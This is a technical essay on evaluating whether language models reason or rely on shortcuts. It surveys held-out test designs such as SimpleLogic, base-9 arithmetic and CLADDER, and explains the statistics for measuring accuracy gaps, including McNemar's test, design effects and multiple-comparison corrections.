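The held-out type must be one the model can derive from what it was taught. Suppose a model has learned to conclude from "Every philosopher is mortal" and "Hermes is a philosopher" that Hermes is mortal. It has also learned to turn "Every philosopher is mortal" into "Whoever is not mortal is not a philosopher". If it is then told that Hermes is not mortal, it can combine the two inferences to conclude that he is not a philosopher. If the model had not been trained on the second inference, a failure here might only mean that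 it had not been taught enough.

Builders can hold out at least five things:

| Held out | Example of training | Example of test |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Tables about people and albums | Tables about diseases |
| Rule or argument form | Hermes is a philosopher, so he is mortal | Hermes is not mortal, so he is not a philosopher |
| Number of steps | Arguments with two premises | Arguments with four premises |
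| Combination of known parts | "Jump" and "walk twice" | "Jump twice" |
| Way of sampling problems | Choose the rules, then work out the answers | Choose the answers, then find rules that fit |

Success on one held-out type of reasoning doesn't guarantee success on another. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024) cites earlier work in which models that were prompted with examples and wrote out their steps could use logical rules missing from those examples, but couldn't extend their reasoning to longer proofs.

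### New subject matter

*INFOTABS* (Gupta, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) tests models on both new subject matter and small edits. It is an NLI dataset in which each premise is a fact table from a Wikipedia article. Besides an ordinary test set, it has one in which experts changed about two words per hypothesis to turn entailments into contradictions and vice versa. A third set uses tables on subjects missing from the training data, such as diseases and festivals. Each set has 1,800 items.

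The table shows results for people and for two versions of RoBERTa-large, both of which output only a label. In training and testing, the second version got a randomly chosen wrong table with every hypothesis, so it could learn only from the hypotheses.

| | Ordinary | Edited | New subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.0% | 83.9% | 79.3% |
| RoBERTa-large, right table | 75.1% | 69.0% | 64.6% |
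| RoBERTa-large, wrong table | 65.1% | 52.6% | 50.2% |

People did equally well on the ordinary and edited sets, so greater difficulty probably isn't why the model scored six points lower on the edited set. The true effect is probably larger, because the experts didn't edit the neutral hypotheses. If the model's accuracy on those stayed the same, it lost about nine points on the rest.

Results on the new subjects are harder to interpret. People lost almost five points on them, which could account for nearly half of the model's loss of ten. The reasoning required also changed, from an average of 2.3 kinds per ordinary item, by the researchers' count, to 1.8 per item on new subjects. The version with the wrong tables lost 15 points, so cues in the hypotheses had stopped working too. A model could do worse on diseases because it can't reason about them or because its cues for albums no longer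 help, and we can't tell which from this test set.

### New forms of argument

Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020), in *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, wrote 71 valid argument forms and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early text-completing model, on some of them. One training set used only three basic forms and another used eight. The model then had to finish arguments like this one, without writing out any steps:

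Every workmate of Brad is a classmate of James. Every classmate of James is not a classmate of Theodore. So everyone who is a workmate of Brad is ...

The correct ending is "not a classmate of Theodore". After fine-tuning, the largest version tested, with 762 million parameters, gave the full correct ending 60% of the time on forms it had not trained on, up from 11%. But it also gave the exact opposite 17% of the time, up from 1.5%, by leaving out a needed "not" or adding a wrong one. It was almost always right on forms it had trained on.

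When Betz and colleagues supplied the "not" and asked only for the last phrase, the score on new forms rose to 85%. This is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks, because a model can find "classmate of Theodore" in the example by elimination, since the other two phrases have already appeared twice. Getting the "not" right depends more on the logic, and among the new forms, the model did worst on those with negations.

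They also tried the argument about Hermes, which has a different form from the three basic ones. In all 100 attempts, the large model trained on those three forms concluded that Hermes is not a philosopher. The same model before fine-tuning did so only twice, as did a smaller version with the same training, so the training alone was not enough. This is a single argument repeated 100 times, so the average of 60% is a better guide.

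### New combinations of known parts

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In one version, the training data included many combinations of other verbs but "jump" only by itself. The networks correctly translated only about 1% of commands such as "jump twice". In COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, a network translates sentences into logical forms. For example, a noun that appeared only as a subject in training might appear as an object in the test. Networks scored 96–99% on ordinary items and 16–35% on new combinations. In both tests, the networks output only the translation.

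Later work overturned much of this. In 2021, Róbert Csordás and colleagues raised a similar network's score on COGS from 35% to 81%, mostly by choosing better training settings. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues got at least 99% on SCAN from a version of GPT-3 by giving it 14 examples and having it break each command into smaller ones before translating. But SCAN had been public for years, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the model had already seen the combinations.

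### Longer arguments

Bertolazzi and colleagues used syllogisms, arguments about how three categories relate. For instance, "All siameses are cats" and "Some felines are not cats" together imply that some felines are not siameses. A model had to choose from nine conclusions, including "Nothing follows". The researchers fine-tuned two models on two-premise syllogisms with invented words, then tested them on longer ones. To lengthen a syllogism, they replaced a premise such as "All A are B" with "All A are C" and "All C are B".

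| Model | 2 premises | 3 premises | 4 premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, asked for steps | 44.6% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, five examples of the same form | 53.7% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B, asked for steps | 18.2% | 11.1% | 7.9% |
| Pythia 1.4B, fine-tuned | 83.3% | 67.1% | 53.6% |

We should expect some decline even without a shortcut, because each extra inference is another chance for error. If Llama drew each inference correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would score 98% with three premises and 97% with four. It scored 94% and 85%, so length led to more errors than this accumulation would explain. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect a sophisticated form of pattern matching. Still, 85% is far above the model's score before fine-tuning, so it had learned something that carried over.

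Pythia's scores need more caution. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one right conclusion, and on a related set of two-premise syllogisms, 74% of the fine-tuned Pythia's answers contradicted themselves. Usually these answers stated that nothing follows and then gave a conclusion anyway. Only 0.3% of Llama's answers were contradictory.

More recent work suggests that the mix of training problems matters a great deal. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes using rewards for right final answers to train transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. Models whose training included simple problems could solve problems more complex than any they had trained on. Training only on problems of the target complexity worked badly. A failure on longer problems may therefore reflect the training set more than the limits of what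 that kind of model can learn.

### The same problems, sampled differently

The most revealing held-out test may be one in which the training and test problems need exactly the same rules. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, built such a test, called SimpleLogic. Each problem has some facts about Alice, some rules and a query. Here is a small one:

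- Facts: Alice is kind. Alice is quiet.
- Rules: If kind and quiet, then patient. If patient, then happy. If tall, then proud.
- Query: Is Alice happy?

The facts and the first rule imply that Alice is patient, and the second rule then implies that she is happy, so the answer is "true" and the problem has a depth of two. "Alice is proud" counts as false because nothing proves that she is tall. Real SimpleLogic problems use 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules, and depths from 0 to 6. The adjectives' meanings don't affect the answer, and the wording never varies.

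Zhang and colleagues first chose BERT's parameters by hand to prove that it can solve these problems. The first layer sorts the text into facts, rules and query. Each later layer applies every rule whose conditions hold and adds the results to the list of facts. A version with n layers can solve any problem that needs up to n − 2 steps, and the standard 12-layer BERT built this way got every problem right up to a depth of 10. So if a trained BERT fails at depth 6, it isn't because the network is too small. The proof doesn't show whether training would find these parameters.

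Zhang and colleagues then needed to generate training problems. Picking uniformly from all possible problems would not work, since over 99.99% of them have the maximum 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so they used two other methods. In the rule-first method, they picked facts and rules at random and then worked out which adjectives were true of Alice. In the label-first method, they decided at random which adjectives were true and then picked facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, but the two produce the same problem with different frequencies.

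They trained BERT on problems from one method and tested it on problems from both. BERT answered only "true" or "false". The columns show its accuracy at each depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 96.0% | 90.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
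| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 66.9% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 59.5% | 65.6% | 69.2% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.0% |

BERT was nearly perfect on new problems from the method it had trained on, but sometimes did little better than chance on problems from the other method. It could learn each kind of problem when it trained on it, so the drop wasn't because the problems were too hard. When trained on both kinds, BERT still generalized poorly. It scored 95.6% at depth 6 on the mixture, but 55.2% when the label-first method was adjusted to give problems more alternative proofs.

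### A cue that comes with the logic

Part of the explanation is that the number of rules in a problem is an unintended cue to the answer. Adding a rule can make more things provable but never fewer, so a query is more likely to be true in a problem with many rules. In the rule-first data, the answer was "true" for 50% of problems with 38 rules and 93% of problems with 80 rules, so a model can beat guessing by estimating the number of rules.

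To see whether BERT did this, Zhang and colleagues made a version of the rule-first data in which "true" and "false" were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, the BERT trained on the original data scored 88.3% on the balanced problems, seven points lower than on the original ones. They attribute the whole drop to the cue, but a BERT trained on the balanced data also scored almost three points lower on the balanced problems than on the original ones, so the balanced problems are probably a little harder.

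Balancing the training data also raised accuracy on label-first problems at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%, but most of the failure remains unexplained. Many other patterns in the data could contribute to it. For example, problems with more facts are more often true, and problems whose rules have more conditions are more often false.

Removing several cues at once soon becomes impractical. Suppose a share p of the problems with some feature are true, where p is more than half. To balance them, the builder keeps all the false ones and an equal number of true ones, which is a fraction 2(1 − p) of the total. To end up with as many problems as before, the builder has to generate k times as many:

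k = 1 / [2(1 − p)]

Of the rule-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, so k is a little over 5. Of those that also average about 2.7 adjectives per rule, 97.5% are true, so k is 20. Of those that also have 58 rules, 99.1% are true, so k is about 56. The adjective average counts a rule's conclusion as well as its conditions, and treats each fact as a rule with one adjective.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. That is right by the working definition used for these tests, because its accuracy depended on things that don't affect the answer. But a BERT model that gets 90% of unfamiliar four-step problems right has presumably learned more than a few crude statistics. It may have learned a procedure that is close to the right one but works only on shallow problems.

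Stronger models have since done much better on such problems. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy et al., 2025) introduced new SimpleLogic-style problems with depths up to 11. GPT-5, a reasoning model, got all of them right, including versions with random strings such as "a#d}" in place of the adjectives. Claude Opus 4.1, also with reasoning, scored 93% with ordinary words and 65% with random strings. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 64% and 65%. Smaller models fine-tuned on depths up to 7 still got worse with depth, averaging about 90% on the shallowest problems and 50% on the deepest. The paper didn't repeat the comparison between sampling methods, but a model that makes no errors on problems this deep is probably not relying on the number of rules.

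### Familiar tasks under altered rules

It is hard to hold anything out of a large commercial model's training, because the developer has already trained it on much of the internet. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, instead made familiar tasks unusual by changing a rule in each. One of their 11 tasks was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. Addition in base 9 uses the method children learn at school, except that the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 15, you add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three ones, so you write 3 and carry 1. The answer is 43, whereas in base 10 it is 42.

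The table shows results for GPT-4. The last row tests whether the model understood the instruction, using a task where it only had to give the next number after a given one.

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Written steps | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Written steps, 16 examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
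| Next number | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |

GPT-4 understood base 9 well enough to count in it 90% of the time, but it added correctly only 39% of the time, even when it wrote out its steps. Its accuracy seems to have depended more on how common a base was in its training data than on how difficult the base was. It did worse in bases 9 and 11, the closest to base 10, than in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use.

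The 16 examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88%, so it could do most of these sums, including many it got wrong without the examples. Wu and colleagues stress the gap that remained, but they also accept that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. A mix of the two fits these numbers better than either one alone.

Other tasks gave similar results. When the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a chess opening was legal fell from 88% to 54% (chance is 50%). Wu and colleagues did not test people on these tasks. They suggest that people would also do worse at first but could adapt given enough time, which seems likely for base 9 but less obvious for chess.

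Smaller models that write out their reasoning still have this problem. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 75% to 41% when the questions contained rules that contradict known facts, and a 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 64% to 36%. Their written reasoning tended to use the known fact instead of the rule. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested small reasoning models on arithmetic in bases 10 and 7. They solved every base-10 addition problem and did worst on base-7 multiplication. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 failed 6% of the base-7 multiplication problems at one problem size and 74% at the next size up.

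### Was the held-out type really new?

The researchers who trained BERT on SimpleLogic knew which logic problems it had been trained on, because they had generated all of them. Nobody knows this about a model trained on a large share of the web. Base-9 addition, for example, appears in textbooks and forum posts, and Wu and colleagues admit they can't know how often any of their altered tasks appeared in GPT-4's training data.

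This uncertainty matters more when a model succeeds than when it fails. If a model fails at base-9 addition, the failure is no less serious if its training data included examples of it. If it succeeds, it may have generalised from base 10, or it may have practised base 9 in training. A high score shows that the model can do base-9 addition, but not that it could do another unfamiliar task.

One remedy is to control the training data, which usually means using a small model. *Nothing from Something* (2026) used a model the size of GPT-2, pre-trained on filtered web text, and tested its arithmetic on one held-out digit at a time. The model generalised most easily to digits in the middle of the range and had more trouble near zero and near the digit at which carrying starts, which was nine in base 10 and seven in base 8. The results are clean, but the model is far weaker than the ones people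 use.

For large models, builders can keep test items private, as with GSM1k, or write them after the model's training ended, as with the NLI items from recent Wikipedia text. Both methods protect against memorised items, but they don't make the type of reasoning new, since a sentence written last month can need the same inference as thousands of older ones. Outsiders also can't check private items for cues, and newly written items lose their protection when developers train the next model.

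### Cues made by the generator

A program that generates fresh problems on demand can still go wrong, though it seems to avoid most of this. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* is a case study of CLADDER, a generator released in 2023 that makes yes/no questions about cause and effect from a set of variables, a diagram of which ones influence which, and some probabilities.

A typical question might say that 40% of people who skip a treatment recover, compared with 60% of those who take it, and ask whether taking it makes recovery more likely. The comparison alone can't show this, because healthier people may be more likely to take the treatment. A careful reasoner would use the diagram to adjust for such influences. But in CLADDER's questions of this type, comparing the first two percentages almost always gives the right answer, even when the question contains seven percentages. Another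 type asks whether one thing affects another, but the underlying answer is always no, so the correct response depends only on whether the question contains "not".

The researchers trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on features such as a question's length, its first two probabilities and the presence of certain words, and it scored 87%. They also generated almost 10,000 new questions and found that GPT-5.5, with reasoning, did as well on the public questions as on the new ones. This is evidence against memorisation of individual questions, but a model that had seen the public questions could have learned the generator's patterns, which the new questions share. Four open models that started at 52–64% all scored above 94% after fine-tuning on 16,000 public examples.

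The study concludes from this that current models most likely score well by exploiting such patterns. I am less sure, given its own breakdown by question type.

 The random forest's cues can't account for all of the scores:

| | All questions | Answer is always "no effect" | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 100% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct | 84.4% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
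| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | 93.5% | 69.7% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol missed many of the questions with the simplest pattern, which should have been easy for a model that had learned the generator's regularities. It did very well on questions where the random forest did no better than chance. It may have used subtler cues on those questions, but the study doesn't identify any.

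Two other findings are also less decisive than they appear. When the researchers removed the background conditions and the diagram, five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. This shows that the questions can be answered without the diagram but, as with other partial-input tests, not that the models ignore the diagram when they have it. Removing the probabilities is a stronger test because it makes the answer impossible to calculate. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

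The researchers also report that leading models scored about 50% on CounterBench, a similar set of causal questions, when told to answer in one word. Yet *CounterBench* (2025) reports that the older GPT-4o got 100% of the benchmark's basic questions right with a more structured prompting method, so the one-word prompt may explain much of the failure.

The evidence that CLADDER is a poor test is stronger than the evidence that the models can't reason causally. If a random forest can score 87% without any causal reasoning, the same score from a language model is no evidence of causal reasoning. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* recommends keeping generators private or, failing that, always reporting the score of a simple model trained on the generator's output. Reporting that score takes little effort and needs no secrecy, though a simple model will miss complicated cues. A builder could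 also follow Zhang and colleagues by writing two generators that cover the same problems in different ways, then checking whether a model trained on one can solve problems from the other.

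## Measuring the gap

A model may do worse on diagnostic items because it relies on a shortcut, because the edits made the items harder, because any change of wording lowers its accuracy, or by chance. Carefully chosen comparisons can rule out some of these explanations, and statistical tests can show how plausible chance is as an explanation.

### Choosing the comparison

The most useful comparison is between a model's accuracy on the original items and its accuracy on edited versions of the same items. The accuracy gap is the first minus the second.

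Researchers also need a control change, which alters the items about as much as the main edit but should not lower accuracy. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made changes that should have been harmless to six multiple-choice tests and asked models for only the letter of the answer. Averaged across the tests, the most damaging word-level change on each, such as adding typos or spaces, lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. A typical change would lower accuracy less, but a five-point drop after a targeted edit could easily have nothing to do with what the edit targets.

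Subtracting the control's gap gives a better estimate of the shortcut's effect:

difference between gaps = gap after the targeted edit − gap after the control change

In Qu and Gomes's experiment with word problems, this difference is 11.8 points for Llama 3.3 70B (17.0 for the tempting clause minus 5.2 for the neutral filler with digits).

A poorly chosen control can mislead. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured changes in models' internal activations, not their accuracy. Edits that changed an item's meaning had more effect than superficial edits, but rewordings that kept the meaning also had a large effect, sometimes larger than that of the meaning-changing edits. A comparison with superficial edits alone is therefore not enough to show that the activations reflected meaning.

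Researchers should also calculate the gap separately for each label, because an average can hide opposite changes, as it did for Llama 2 13B on HANS. *NumPert* (2025), which edits numbers in factual claims, likewise separates edits that make a true claim false from edits that don't change the label.

Missing answers can distort the comparison too. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a base model gave no readable verdict on 281 of 750 claims, while a fine-tuned version always gave one. When each model was scored only on its readable verdicts, the fine-tuned model seemed 2.1 points worse. On the 469 claims that both models answered, the difference was 1.1 points and could easily have been due to chance.

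### A paired test

Suppose a model answers 400 items before and after an edit, with these results:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 310 | 30 |
| Wrong before the edit | 12 | 48 |

Its accuracy falls from 85% (340 items) to 80.5% (322 items), so the gap is 4.5 points. The usual way to check whether chance could explain a gap between paired results is McNemar's test, which uses only the items where the model went from right to wrong (b) or from wrong to right (c):

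χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The other 358 items carry no information about a difference, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains. The statistic is (30 − 12)² / 42, or 7.7, which gives a p-value of about 0.0055. If the edit were equally likely to help or hurt, a difference at least this large would occur about once in 180 tests.

Now suppose 60 items go from right to wrong and 42 from wrong to right. The gap is still 4.5 points, but the statistic is 18² / 102, or 3.2, and p is about 0.07. The same net loss is weaker evidence when the model's answers change more in both directions.

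The standard error of the gap, which measures its uncertainty, is:

SE = √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n

With n = 400, the standard error is 1.6 points in the first case and 2.5 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals (±1.96 standard errors) are therefore 1.4 to 7.6 points and −0.4 to 9.4 points, respectively.

Treating the original and edited items as unrelated sets would raise the standard error in the first case to 2.7 points and p to about 0.09, so a researcher might dismiss a gap that the paired test supports. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the extra precision from pairing "free" because it needs no new data.

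The χ² formula is an approximation that works badly when few answers change. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents software that switches to an exact calculation when fewer than 25 answers change. For our first case, the exact p-value is about 0.008, which leads to the same conclusion.

The results should include both counts because they can nearly cancel each other out. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes this point about rewording questions and shuffling answer options. If 50 of our 400 items changed from right to wrong and another 50 changed from wrong to right, the gap would be zero even though a quarter of the items had changed.

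Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, used McNemar's test to look for shortcuts in GPT-4 and other models that predate reasoning models. In one experiment, they changed the animals, and sometimes the numbers, in a well-known puzzle about racing 25 horses. GPT-4 and Claude more often solved only the original than only the altered version. The test shows that the changes mattered, but changing the numbers may also make the puzzle harder. All the versions also come from one puzzle, however many the researchers generate.

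A researcher can also estimate in advance how many items a study needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula reduces to:

n ≈ 7.85 × (share of answers that change − gap²) / gap²

Detecting a gap of 4.5 points takes about 400 independent items if 10.5% of answers change, as in our first case, and about 980 if 25.5% change, as in the second.

### Comparing two gaps

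To learn whether one model has a larger gap than another, or whether written reasoning reduces a gap, researchers need to test the difference between the two gaps, not each gap separately. Suppose model A has a gap of 5 points and model B has a gap of 3, each with a standard error of 2. Only A's gap is statistically significant. But the difference between the gaps is just 2 points, with a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, if the two estimates are independent. So there is little evidence that A's gap is larger.

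If both models answered the same items, the researcher can calculate a difference for each item, scoring right answers as 1 and wrong answers as 0:

d = (A's original score − A's edited score) − (B's original score − B's edited score)

The average of d is the difference between the gaps, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √n. The same method works for comparing a targeted edit with a control, with the two edits in place of the two models.

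### Many variants of few templates

These formulas assume that the items are independent, which is wrong when many of them come from one template. The design effect, a standard quantity in survey statistics, measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of variants per template, and ρ is the correlation between scores on variants of the same template. The variants are independent if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1 they all give the same result, so each template counts as only one item.

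GSM-Symbolic has 100 templates with 50 variants each. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 5,000 items give about as much precision as 5,000 / 25.5 = 196 independent ones. With 10 variants per template, the 1,000 items would be equivalent to about 182. Even an unlimited number of variants would be equivalent to no more than 200, so a builder who wants more precision should write more templates.

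*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this on GSM-Symbolic with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that writes out its solutions, and found a ρ of about 0.74. The model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the model's overall score in only 51% of the 10-template samples.

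The correlation can be much lower. When Qiu grouped software-repair tasks by the project they came from, differences between projects typically accounted for only about 3% of the variation in results. Researchers therefore have to estimate ρ from their own data or from earlier results on similar items.

For an accuracy gap, the relevant correlation is between the changes in score, not between the scores themselves. If a model fails every version of a hard template, before and after the edit, that template adds to the correlation between scores but contributes nothing to the gap. The design effect for the gap may therefore be smaller than the one for accuracy. A researcher can avoid having to calculate it by resampling whole templates, as Długosz and colleagues did with GSM-Symbolic:

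1. Group each original item with all its edited versions and controls.
2. Draw templates at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the test set. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Keep every item in each drawn template and recalculate the gap.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps is the confidence interval.

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) uses 10,000 such draws to test six models on small edits to French text, keeping questions about the same passage together.

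Problems with a common origin must all go in the same group. GSM-Symbolic's longer problems come from the same 100 originals as its shorter ones. Qiu first divided the templates within each difficulty level into a small set for estimating ρ and a larger one for checking the predictions. Most of the original questions behind the small set were also behind the larger one, so Qiu redid the analysis, splitting by original question instead.

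Resampling works poorly with few templates, because a small sample gives a poor estimate of how much templates vary. In Qiu's experiment, the resulting intervals contained the right score 97% of the time with 50 templates but only 85% with 10. Estimating ρ from 15 other questions and multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect raised the 10-template figure to 93%.

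Whether to allow for the choice of templates depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the items in a test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns all similar items. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that a model relies on a shortcut usually concerns more than the templates in the test, so it needs the wider interval, which allows for the choice of templates.

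### Floors and ceilings

A fall of 5 points can mean different things at different starting points. If accuracy falls from 98% to 93%, the number of errors rises 3.5 times. If it falls from 60% to 55%, the number rises by only an eighth. Odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, reflect this difference:

odds = p / (1 − p)

| Accuracy | Odds before | Odds after | After ÷ before |
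|---|---|---|---|
| 98% to 93% | 49 | 13.3 | 0.27 |
| 60% to 55% | 1.5 | 1.22 | 0.81 |

Drops from 98% to 93% and from 60% to 55% are both 5 points, but the first reduces the odds of a correct answer much more. To reduce the odds by the same factor from 60%, accuracy would have to fall to 29%.

However, odds don't account for guessing. If each item has two possible answers, a model that falls from 60% to 55% has lost half its advantage over chance, while one that falls from 98% to 93% has lost about a tenth. The retained share R that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used would therefore rank the first loss as larger, whereas odds rank the second as larger. Odds are better for measuring how much more often a model fails, and R for measuring how much of its performance remains. Reporting both raw accuracies and the chance level lets readers calculate either.

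*The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (2020) describes the same difficulty in comparing people with early models that gave only answers. Both groups' accuracy fell by similar amounts on altered sentences. People's errors rose more relative to how many they had made before, but the models had started with much lower accuracy and had "not much more to lose".

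A model that is already guessing on the original items can show a gap only if the edited items push it below chance. When scores are near the maximum, the test may be too easy to reveal any weakness. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network for AI evaluation, warns that tests that are too easy or too hard are not useful for comparing models.

The usual standard error formula, √[p(1 − p)/n], also fails when a model gets all 100 edited items right, because it gives an error of zero, as if the model's accuracy were known to be perfect. The Wilson interval, which Chandrahas's software also provides, runs from about 96% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, find that standard error bars are usually much too narrow on small tests and advise against using them with fewer than a few hundred items.

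### Sampling each answer more than once

Many models generate text partly at random, so their answers can change even when the item doesn't. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each item and was run twice on the same items, it would on average get 32% of them right in one run and wrong in the other (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A researcher who ran the original items once and the edited items once could mistake this random variation for sensitivity to the edit.

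Running the originals twice shows how many answers change without any edit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly compares two samples from the same model, where there is no real effect to find.

Averaging several answers per item also reduces the noise. The uncertainty in a score has two sources:

total variance = variance between items + average variance between answers to the same item

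Sampling K answers per item divides the last term by K but leaves the variance between items unchanged. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, sampling four answers per item instead of one halves the total variance, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

Pairing can make averaging more effective because it removes much of the variation between items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that once the results were paired, variation between answers to the same item was usually the larger source of noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between two typical models was 11 points with unpaired single answers, and pairing and averaging together reduced it to between 2 and 4 points.

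When a model answers each item several times, each item's score is a fraction, so the researcher should use the standard error of the paired differences instead of McNemar's test. Treating 10 answers to each of 400 items as 4,000 independent results would be the same mistake as treating variants as independent.

Lowering the model's temperature can remove the randomness in its answers, but Miller advises against this unless the low setting is the one under study. Lowering the temperature changes the model's behavior and can turn a 60% chance of a right answer into a certain success and a 40% chance into a certain failure. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance between items.

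### Testing many models

At the usual 5% significance level, a test of a model with no real gap has a 1 in 20 chance of finding one. If 20 such models were tested and their results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Results from models tested on the same items aren't independent, but testing more models still makes a false alarm more likely. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and found at least one false difference among the six pairs 19% of the time.

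Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The researcher orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. The researcher stops at the first p-value that is too large. With 20 models, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0025. The 4.5-point gap in our first case, with a p-value of 0.0055, would not be significant.

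Mandujano Reyes also compared six non-reasoning models, each with about seven billion parameters, on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. The correction must cover every test the researcher ran, including tests on other edits and any that the paper leaves out.

Holm's method is strict, so it can miss real gaps. Jiang and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. This procedure is reasonable for a first survey of many models, but a claim about a particular model needs stronger evidence.

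### What to report

A report of an accuracy gap should state:

- the exact models and settings, including whether they could write out reasoning and how many answers the researchers sampled per item
- accuracy before and after the edit, for each label, along with the chance level
- the gap after a control change, and the difference between the two gaps
- how many items went from right to wrong and from wrong to right
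- how many answers were missing or unreadable, and how the researchers scored them
- the number of items and the number of templates or other sources behind them
- a confidence interval for the gap, with the method used to calculate it
- how many models and edits the researchers tested, and how they corrected for this

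## Finding out why a model failed

Even a large and statistically reliable gap has several possible causes. The test may be faulty, the prompt may have been misleading, the training data may have lacked a certain kind of item, or the training run may have produced a poor result by chance. Five checks help separate these causes, though outsiders can't carry out the last two on most commercial models.

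| Check | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Run a simple rule, a solver and people on the test | The rule passes, or the solver or the people fail | The test is faulty |
| Reword the prompt and allow written reasoning | The gap closes | The model can do the task, but the first prompt didn't bring this out |
| Train on a few diagnostic items | The gap closes and ordinary accuracy holds | The original training data lacked such items |
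| Repeat the training with new random seeds | The gap varies widely | The training data didn't settle which rule the model would learn |
| Look inside the model | The error starts at a particular stage | The cause lies in or before that stage |

### Testing the test

A program that follows the suspected shortcut should fail a diagnostic test, and a program that solves the problems properly should get full marks. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, found that an NLI set meant to require numerical reasoning did not meet the first requirement, because a program with three simple rules scored over 80%. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those items were labeled neutral.

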